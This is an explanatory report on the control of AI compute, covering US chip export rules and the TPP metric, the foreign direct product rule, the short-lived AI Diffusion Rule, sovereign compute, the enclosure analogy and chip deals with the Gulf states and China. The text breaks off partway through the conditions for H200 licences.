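# Who Controls Access to AI Compute: Export Controls, Sovereign Computing and Gatekeepers

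## What AI compute is and how access to it is controlled

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. In practice it means specialised chips, most of them in data centres, and the time that customers buy on them. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes far less calculation for each answer but is repeated for every user. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and few companies, universities or even states own that many. Most depend on somebody else for access, such as a licensing office, a cloud company, or a committee that allocates time on a public machine. A gatekeeper is a body that can grant, condition or withdraw this access.

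An organisation can use compute in three ways. It can buy chips and install them in its own building. It can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider and use them over a network. Or it can pay to send questions to a finished model on a developer's servers.

These arrangements differ most when access ends. An owner whose supplier stops selling can keep using its existing chips until they fail or become too outdated. A renter loses the machines as soon as the cloud company closes the account, but can move its data and its own models to another provider, if one will accept it as a customer. Someone who only calls a model cannot take it elsewhere, because the developer keeps the weights. Open-weight models partly solve this problem because anyone can download them and the developer cannot take back the copies, but users still need chips to run them.

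### The firms at each step

The best-known step is chip design, which the American company Nvidia dominates. Analysts usually convert AI chips into "H100 equivalents", named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, about 65.5% of the total for the five designers compared in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google came next with 976,000, or a little over a fifth. AMD shipped 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000.

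Few of these designers make their own chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips outside China, while Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. TSMC depends on ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Memory and packaging (the joining of processor and memory into one unit) are also bottlenecks. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how much of the world's advanced capacity for both goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

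Ownership of the finished chips is also increasingly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Companies that run data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributed to the chips Google designs for itself, called TPUs. Four of the five rent capacity to outsiders on a large scale, while Meta has mostly kept its capacity for its own use. American providers hold 75% of the world market for cloud services of all kinds, including those unrelated to AI, according to The Republic of Agora (2025).

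The next group is the companies that develop the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. These companies probably do not use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of under 4 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. The 16 million estimate assumes that chips take three months to get from sale to use, and a longer delay would raise the three companies' share.

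China is a separate market, where Chinese makers took nearly 41% of AI accelerator sales in 2025 and Nvidia took 55%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000 cards. These are shares of cards, not of computing power, so they cannot be compared directly with the worldwide figures.

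### How regulators measure a chip

A government that wants to restrict powerful chips needs a definition of "powerful". The United States uses total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on commercial technology. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The number of operations per second they advertise therefore normally already includes this doubling.

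An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. When bit lengths give different results, BIS uses the highest. "Dense" excludes the speedup that many chips get by skipping zeros in suitably arranged data. Manufacturers often advertise the faster rate, which would double the H100's TPP, but BIS ignores it.

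The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fell under the main control if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of its advanced silicon in square millimetres, reached 5.92. Without that second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. TPP is still a crude measure because it leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its connections to other chips. Both matter a great deal when running large models, so a chip below the threshold can still be very good at some tasks.

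### Licences, and goods made abroad

A US export licence is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter looks up the item's classification on the Commerce Control List (chips above the TPP threshold are classified as 3A090), then checks it against the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination needs a licence and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS before shipping. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, refuse it or return the application without a decision. The decision depends heavily on the presumption officials start with. Under the 2023 rule, they presumed denial for Macau and for the arms-embargoed countries on the US list known as D:5, which includes China. For other destinations that required a licence, they presumed approval unless the buyer had its headquarters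 or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Saudi Arabia therefore faced a presumption of denial. BIS has changed its chip rules repeatedly since.

Anyone refused an export license has little recourse. The applicant is usually the seller, so the foreign buyer is often not a party to the decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the system, exempts the system from the general federal law on court review of agency decisions and from the duty to consult the public before making a rule. BIS introduced its first AI chip controls in October 2022 and took comments afterwards. When companies complained, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It did allow 30 days before most of the 2023 changes took effect.

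Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so the US also controls some goods made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to US regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It is also covered if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, which can be a testing machine, is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip plant has equipment of that kind. If a company in Shanghai designs a chip above the threshold and hires a Taiwanese foundry to make it, the foundry therefore needs a licence from BIS to ship the chip if it knows the chip is going to China, even though no part of the transaction takes place in the United States. The rule applies only when both the product and the destination match its criteria. In 2023,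 BIS expanded the list of destinations for advanced chips from China and Macau to several dozen countries.

### Why compute is not a natural commons

People who object to this concentration sometimes say compute should be a commons. Economists classify goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning somebody can easily keep non-payers out.

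| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: bread, an hour on a chip | Common-pool resources: fish in the open sea |
| **Not rival** | Club goods: a subscription broadcast | Public goods: a published theorem |

Compute is a private good, like bread. Two users cannot have the same hour of the same chip, and the owner can keep others out with a locked door or a password. Model weights are different because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. A developer can keep weights secret or publish them, but anyone who wants to run them still needs chips.

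Compute will not become a commons by itself, as a fishery is until someone manages to police it, but rules can make it a shared resource. Many states and groups of universities buy computers and divide the hours by merit, need or lottery, an arrangement that lasts only as long as they keep paying for it. English villages also shared land by rule and custom, until Parliament changed the rules.

### Enclosure

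Enclosure means turning a resource that many people used by shared right or custom into one that an owner or authority can close to them. The word comes from English farmland. Before enclosure, a typical parish had meadows, marsh, pasture and large open fields in which each farmer owned scattered strips. Local people could graze animals on the fields after the harvest, cut turf for fuel, gather bracken and dig clay. Enclosing a whole parish once took the agreement of every landowner, but in the eighteenth century Parliament offered a way to do it even if some refused. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes this process in detail.

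The promoters hired a lawyer to draft a Bill and pinned notice of their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament the Bill and a list of the landowners, showing the value of each holding and whether its owner consented. Parliament usually expected consent from the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, measured by value, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones. A committee of MPs checked the Bill against Parliament's standing orders, and the House voted. Commissioners named in the Act, usually three, then had the parish surveyed, heard claims, laid out roads and awarded each owner a compact block. Anyone who disagreed with the award could appeal to a court.

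Compensation went to people who could prove a right. Owners of strips received land in exchange, as did owners of tithes, the claim on a tenth of the parish's produce. In Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families, including the tithe owners, held 63% of the parish after enclosure. People who used the common by habit had informal rights that were difficult to establish, and some received nothing. Those who received land had to pay a share of the costs, which averaged at least £12 an acre. A farmer with 20 acres could owe £240, almost five years' income, payable at once. Many presumably sold their land. The Cato Institute's *Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* cites earlier research which found that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure and did not change in the others.

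The historian E. P. Thompson called this "a plain enough case of class robbery". Most scholars now think that the commissioners were honest and followed the law with some care, though the result could still be very unequal.

Heldring and colleagues estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%, using data on about 3,600 parishes. Simple comparisons between parishes are misleading because those that petitioned for enclosure had the most to gain. The study therefore used partly accidental differences in how often the parliamentary committees that dealt with a parish's neighbours let petitions through. It also found that enclosure raised the Gini coefficient of land values, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22. The average parish had a coefficient of 0.74.

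The 45% figure applies to parishes where the committee's leniency made the difference. The estimated average effect over all parishes is 75 to 78% smaller, or roughly 10 or 11%. A separate comparison of rents in the same study implies a productivity gain of about 7.5%. In 1982, Robert Allen used a traveller's survey of 231 farms from the 1760s and found no significant gain, and slightly lower yields on enclosed land. The evidence best fits a moderate average gain, with large gains in some places. The rise in inequality has less support because nobody had estimated it across England before, but it agrees with the Northamptonshire record and with what the costs would lead one to expect.

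James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, described the spread of intellectual property over facts, ideas and genes as a second enclosure movement in a 2002 essay and again in *The Public Domain* (2008). The old argument for enclosure was that shared land gets overgrazed. Ideas can't be used up, so defenders of stronger intellectual property rights must argue instead that people will not produce knowledge unless they can charge for it. Compute is more like land in this respect, because the supply of chips is limited. But unlike common land or ideas, the chips have had owners since they left the factory, so a company that never had access to them has not lost a common right. The term "enclosure" fits only where people already used something on shared or customary terms and an authority then shut them out.

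### Chokepoints between states

A foreign buyer of chips has no vote in the country that licenses them, and the theory that best describes this position comes from international relations. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks of payments, data or production tend to grow a few heavily connected hubs, because businesses like to connect to whatever everyone else already uses. Nobody planned these hubs as instruments of power, but a state with authority over one can use it in two ways. It can cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also observe what passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

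A state can use the chokepoint or panopticon effect only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. It needs the legal power to make private companies refuse service for the chokepoint effect, and to make them hand over information for the panopticon effect. Privacy law may limit the power to obtain information, as it does in the European Union. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to act together.

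Farrell and Newman tested this on two networks, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could watch this traffic and expel a country's banks, provided they agreed. The United States could also watch internet traffic, because much of it passes through American companies and cables, but it had no domestic law for cutting other states off.

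Two cases are limited evidence, and the paper presents them only as a plausibility probe, but the AI supply chain fits the pattern closely. Its hubs are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so Washington should have to seek agreement from the other two. The foreign direct product rule reduces that need by extending US jurisdiction to a Taiwanese plant that uses American technology. Licensing lets the US government cut buyers off and also observe them, since every application names a buyer and a use. Cloud companies can observe more, such as who rents how many chips and for how long.

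The main disagreement is over how long such power lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. Evidence from the Chinese market partly supports each view. Domestic chipmakers, with American controls as a strong incentive, have reached 41% of the market, but Nvidia was still the largest seller three years after the first controls.

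### Three questions about one data centre

A country with many data centres may still depend on other states or foreign companies for AI compute. Compute sovereignty is a state's ability to keep using AI compute without their consent. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) break it into three questions: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the companies that supply the chips are. They surveyed nine leading public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market.

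One survey counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that only 132 of these, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators. Of those countries, 24 had chips fit for training models, and the other nine had chips fit only for running them. The method misses private clusters, government supercomputers and smaller local clouds, so it understates what some countries have. It also counts regions rather than chips, so a small region counts the same as an enormous one.

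France shows how the location, ownership and chips of a cloud service can place it under the control of different governments. Microsoft and the French company OVHcloud both run data centers in France, where French law applies to them. An American court or agency can also give orders to Microsoft, including orders to produce data that it stores in France, but it has no such power over OVHcloud, which has its headquarters in Roubaix. OVHcloud's AI servers, like most of Microsoft's, nevertheless run on Nvidia hardware. A French ministry that moves its work from Microsoft to OVHcloud therefore reduces the risk of having its account closed on orders from Washington, but remains just as exposed to a future American decision to stop selling chips to France. Such a decision would take years to have a serious effect, since the installed chips would keep working.

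## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide quota on chips that was never enforced

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited US sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The agency published it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule exempted 18 foreign countries and territories, including France, while Portugal, Poland and Switzerland each got a quota. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026. Because the quotas were never enforced, claims about what they would have done are still predictions.

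### Chip controls from 2022 to 2024

BIS began with China, requiring a licence from October 2022 to send advanced chips or the machines that make them there. It had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, plan operations and monitor citizens. At first, a chip counted as advanced only if it had both high processing power and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries. It also applied the requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that company took delivery. In December 2024 BIS added controls on more manufacturing equipment and software, and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip package.

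The 2023 expansion covered many buyers that BIS did not regard as hostile. In October 2024, BIS offered them a pre-approval scheme (Federal Register, 2024). Suppliers could ship chips to an approved data-centre operator, called a "validated end user", without a separate licence for each sale. Operators in D:5 countries could not apply.

Applicants had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers, their security plans, and an account of how much compute each use required. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decided on applications, taking into account whether the operator's own government had given Washington assurances about safe use. An approved operator had to report twice a year and accept inspections by US officials, and BIS could forbid it to supply compute above a set amount to countries of concern. Washington could therefore cut an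 operator off and see from the customer lists who was using its machines, which are the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe.

### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send chips at or above the main 2023 TPP thresholds to any destination. BIS then relaxed this requirement for some buyers.

The exempt group consisted of the United States and 18 other members. Twelve of the 18 were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, and ten EU countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there needed no licence if they signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission. The exemption depended on where both the buyer and its parent company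 were based, so a Polish company's subsidiary in Germany could not use it.

BIS said it had chosen countries that took measures to stop diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain which countries had failed these tests. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

China, the other D:5 countries and Macau stayed under the earlier rules, with a presumption of denial. All remaining countries, well over a hundred, formed a middle group that included India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the excluded European countries.

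BIS had based its earlier controls on the assumption that even a few chips could help a hostile army. Its new limits on these countries dealt with large clusters in neutral or friendly hands, where somebody might divert the chips or steal a model trained on them. BIS cited published reports that Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips.

### The limits in H100s

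BIS set all the quantity limits in TPP. At 15,832 for each H100, the country quota and the small-order exception convert as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 chips

| Limit in a middle-group country | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country quota, fully doubled | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
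| One nationally authorised company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One nationally authorised company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country quota was a single total for all three years. Its equivalent of 49,900 H100s would have been about 0.3% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chips that arrived before 2025 would not have counted, and a chip that broke or left the country would have freed up room. A chip with twice the TPP would have used twice as much of the quota, so buying newer models would not have let a country import more computing power. BIS would have presumed approval until a country reached its limit and refused applications after that.

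A government could increase its country's quota by up to 100% by giving Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. The rule included a list of countries that had done so, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

To use the small-order exception, the exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's certificate within 30 days. Subsidiaries of one parent shared a single allowance. Small orders did not count towards the country quota, which covered only licensed chips.

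### Authorised companies

The rule split the 2024 pre-approval scheme in two. Companies from the exempt countries could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. They could put no more than 25% of their total AI compute outside the exempt group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could install up to 250,000 across the middle group, with at most 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total AI compute in the United States.

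A company from the middle group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time. The authorisation's limit rose each quarter until 2027. BIS meant the limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

Compute owned by either kind of authorised company did not count towards the country quota, and several of these companies could operate in the same country. The rule therefore set no fixed limit on the total compute in a middle-group country. It mainly capped compute outside data centres that the US government had vetted. A single national authorisation would eventually have allowed more than six times as much compute as a country quota.

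Both authorisations required the operator to follow security guidelines and go through a review by several US departments. BIS added a question about contracts with governments or military organisations in D:5 countries. The law firm summary *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (Hogan Lovells, 2025) gives January 2026 as the start date for the baseline security obligations.

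### A national cluster in Portugal

Suppose the Portuguese government had decided in 2025 to build a public cluster of 20,000 H100s. Through small orders, a single public owner could have bought 1,700 chips a year, which would have given it only about 5,100 by the end of 2027. Universities with separate owners could each have bought 1,700 a year, but then Portugal would have had several modest machines instead of a national one.

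Under an ordinary licence, the cluster would have taken 40% of the country's quota, leaving about 30,000 chips until the end of 2027 for every other Portuguese buyer that needed a licence, such as a bank or a telephone company. If private companies had applied first and obtained licences for 35,000 chips, the government could have bought fewer than 15,000. It could not have reserved a share for later, because each application needed a firm purchase order and the licence normally lasted one year.

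The Portuguese government could have offered assurances and asked for a doubled quota, or the cluster's operator could have sought a national authorisation. Either would have solved the shortage, but would have given the US government a say over security at a Portuguese public facility. The only other option was to invite an American cloud company with a universal authorisation. Portugal would then have had plenty of chips on its territory, but could have controlled who used them only through its own laws and its contract with the company.

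### Model weights

BIS also created the first export control on AI model weights. Sending the weights of a closed model abroad would require a licence if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for capability but acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It would normally deny licences for companies from outside the exempt group, because stealing a single copy of the weights would be enough to obtain the model. Companies from inside the group could store weights in most middle-group countries without a licence if the facility met certain security guidelines.

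The control had two large, deliberate gaps. It did not apply to published weights. It also did not apply to a closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one, because there is little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. Each stronger open release could therefore have raised the threshold. People could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the added training did not exceed 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. The control did not affect customers who used a closed model through an app or a programming interface.

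The rule could also apply to foreign models. If a company in Brazil trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US controls, the rule made the model's weights subject to US export law.

The threshold also gives a rough idea of what the chip limits allowed. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed during training, a cluster of 1,700 would need about four years and eight months to perform 10^26 operations, so small orders would not have got anyone close. A country that put its whole quota of 50,000 chips into one cluster could have done it in about two months. BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade, and it was relying on that growth to leave a 50,000-chip cluster well behind.

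### The dispute over the quotas

BIS defended the quotas partly as a help to industry, because publishing limits for three years would let buyers plan. Its better argument was that the quotas gave it leverage, since a foreign operator will accept inspections and expensive security more readily if approval brings 320,000 chips and the alternative is a share of 50,000. BIS wrote that the quotas would encourage companies to seek authorisation. A worldwide licence requirement would also let BIS see where the chips went, which matters if smugglers buy through whichever country has no controls.

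Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule in April 2025 but asked to lower the size limit for unreviewed orders because smugglers might exploit them. Nvidia replied that AI companies should focus on innovation instead of telling tall tales about chips hidden in fake baby bumps.

Nvidia had attacked the rule since the day it came out, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the same day to restrictions on some EU members but not others. The rule treated a German data centre differently from a Polish one, even though the EU is a single market. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would doubt whether they could rely on American supply and would turn to China.

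At its current output, China could not have supplied many of these customers quickly. Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 would have filled fewer than three country quotas, and Nvidia shipped over 20 times as many. Huawei also had a large home market to serve. But data centres and the software written for them last for years, and a government limited to 50,000 American chips has a reason to help a second supplier grow. The long-run worry therefore seems reasonable, though nobody can say how many governments would have helped one.

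Smith favoured keeping the security standards and dropping the quotas, whose value was the main point of disagreement. If operators would accept American standards simply to get a licence, the quotas offended allies for little benefit. The 2024 scheme had no national quotas, but it still gave operators a reason to apply, because their suppliers otherwise needed licences. That suggests a licence requirement alone creates some leverage. A published quota creates more, and it also limits the discretion of the officials who grant the licences. This second advantage became easier to see once the Trump administration turned to separate deals with individual countries.

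BIS expected about 800 additional submissions, with a standard form taking just under half an hour, or about 400 hours in all. The total administrative work is hard to judge, but this estimate looks far too low because it leaves out the negotiations between governments and the security plans behind each authorisation.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

As in 2022, BIS took public comments only after issuing the rule. The comment period ran until 15 May 2025, the day most of the obligations were to begin. The Federal Register records 67 comments. On 13 May, four months into the three-year plan, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it at some point and tell its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime.

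Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said its own approach would keep the United States ahead in AI. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US export law, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Buyers who turned to Huawei because of US limits could therefore still have faced US restrictions.

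The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement. An exporter who sent 5,000 H100s to Portugal without a licence would still have violated it, protected only by the agency's promise not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce could do this by press release. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which has a fast procedure for rejecting rules. GAO rejected Commerce's argument that it was only describing how it would use its discretion while it prepared a new rule. GAO did not rule on the planned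 repeal because it was not yet a final decision. Commerce did not resume enforcement after GAO's ruling.

The non-enforcement policy also put an older control in doubt. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters then asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement along with the rule. The answer would determine whether they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

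On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence for such sales. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the earlier ambiguity to how Commerce rolled back the Diffusion Rule.

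### What BIS kept

A follow-up rule had reached the White House for review by February 2026, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). The official agenda listed a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. BIS's partial repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of a rule mainly about renting chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights.

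Two parts of the rule survived. One is an exception that lets private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive chips to develop, make or store them, provided the final customers are also outside those places. Without it, a licence requirement aimed at data centres could delay a factory that assembles servers.

The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Since the Diffusion Rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology has come under US jurisdiction wherever it is going, but sellers don't need a licence for most destinations. BIS can now add a country to the licensing list without first extending its authority over foreign-made chips sold there. It added five in the same November rule, including Brazil and Malaysia.

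## Chip licences as bargains with the Gulf states and China

In May 2025, the week BIS said it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule, President Trump toured the Gulf and promised large numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had needed US licences since the 2023 expansion. Governments now negotiated the terms instead of relying on a published limit. Washington soon took a similar approach to China, permitting sales of mid-range chips in return for money and, according to one cabinet member, rare-earth magnets.

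### The Gulf agreements

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the official terms. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with several American companies. It would start with a 1-gigawatt data centre and eventually have 5 gigawatts of capacity. Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers could use the compute, and the two governments would tighten identity checks on customers. According to the White House, the UAE also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

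Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The licences came more slowly. Microsoft received one in September 2025 for its data centres in the UAE. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s.

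The 35,000 chips were about a third of what G42 had reportedly been due each year, but their combined performance exceeded the basic quota that the abandoned Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country. A GB300 processor performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of at least 40,000, so one company's 35,000 chips come to at least 1.4 billion TPP. The country quota was 790 million over three years, although data centres with a US authorisation did not count towards it.

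The Commerce Department's approvals of Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. BIS was to monitor compliance, but it was still discussing the requirements with the two companies when Commerce announced the approvals, so another company seeking the same approval could not look up what it would have to do.

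G42's chief executive said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by December 2026 G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, had finished two buildings in Abu Dhabi for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning, the testing of a finished site before regular use, was only beginning. The 200 megawatts is therefore the buildings' capacity and gives little indication of how many chips are working. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the two buildings could hold roughly 100,000. The chips covered by G42's own licence would fill about a third of that space, so most of the first phase depends on licences for other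 companies' chips.

In September 2026, the Saudi company Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah*. It said the work was on schedule despite the American war with Iran.

### Who could switch the Abu Dhabi campus off

The campus is on Emirati land, so the UAE government could cut its electricity or send in the police to seize the machines. But it would struggle to use them for long without spare parts and software updates from the United States. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE began replacing the plan for a single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones.

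The American operators could act fastest, by closing customers' accounts on their own initiative or on orders from Washington. An Emirati hospital that rented compute from an American company on the campus would then lose access, even though the chips a few miles away were still running.

Nvidia has less power over chips it has already sold. It said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and a chip that G42 already has should keep working if Nvidia cuts off contact. Nvidia can stop selling replacements and withdraw support, which would hurt G42 more each year. It has also developed a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, which gives a supplier more information about chips but doesn't by itself let it turn them off.

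BIS could suspend or revoke a licence, which would stop chips that had not yet shipped. It could not take back delivered chips, but their owner would still need permission to resell or move them abroad. An owner that broke the licence conditions could face penalties and a ban on future purchases. This threat is strongest while a campus is still growing. The UAE has built 200 megawatts of a planned 5,000, so losing access to chips would put most of the project at risk.

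The UAE can therefore close the campus on its own, but it needs Washington's consent to expand it or keep it up to date. That falls well short of compute sovereignty, though it gives the UAE more control than renting the same chips in Texas would.

### The H20: a ban, a reprieve and a 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip's TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the controls began, so it needed no licence. TPP does not measure memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than an H100's, which made it good at running large models.

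In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, without first publishing a rule, that the H20 would now need a licence. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, according to Wccftech. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek.

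In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of such chips to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia said in its quarterly filing later that month that officials expected the payment but that no regulation required it.

This arrangement produced very little money, because the Chinese government discouraged the purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

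### The tests for an H200 licence

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. It has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS put the decision into a rule that was published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January and took effect the same day, without prior public comment. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips are well over the limit.

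To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for any of the exporter's advanced chips because of the sale, and the exporter will not divert factory capacity from them.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau will stay within 50% of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, measured in TPP since the product's launch.
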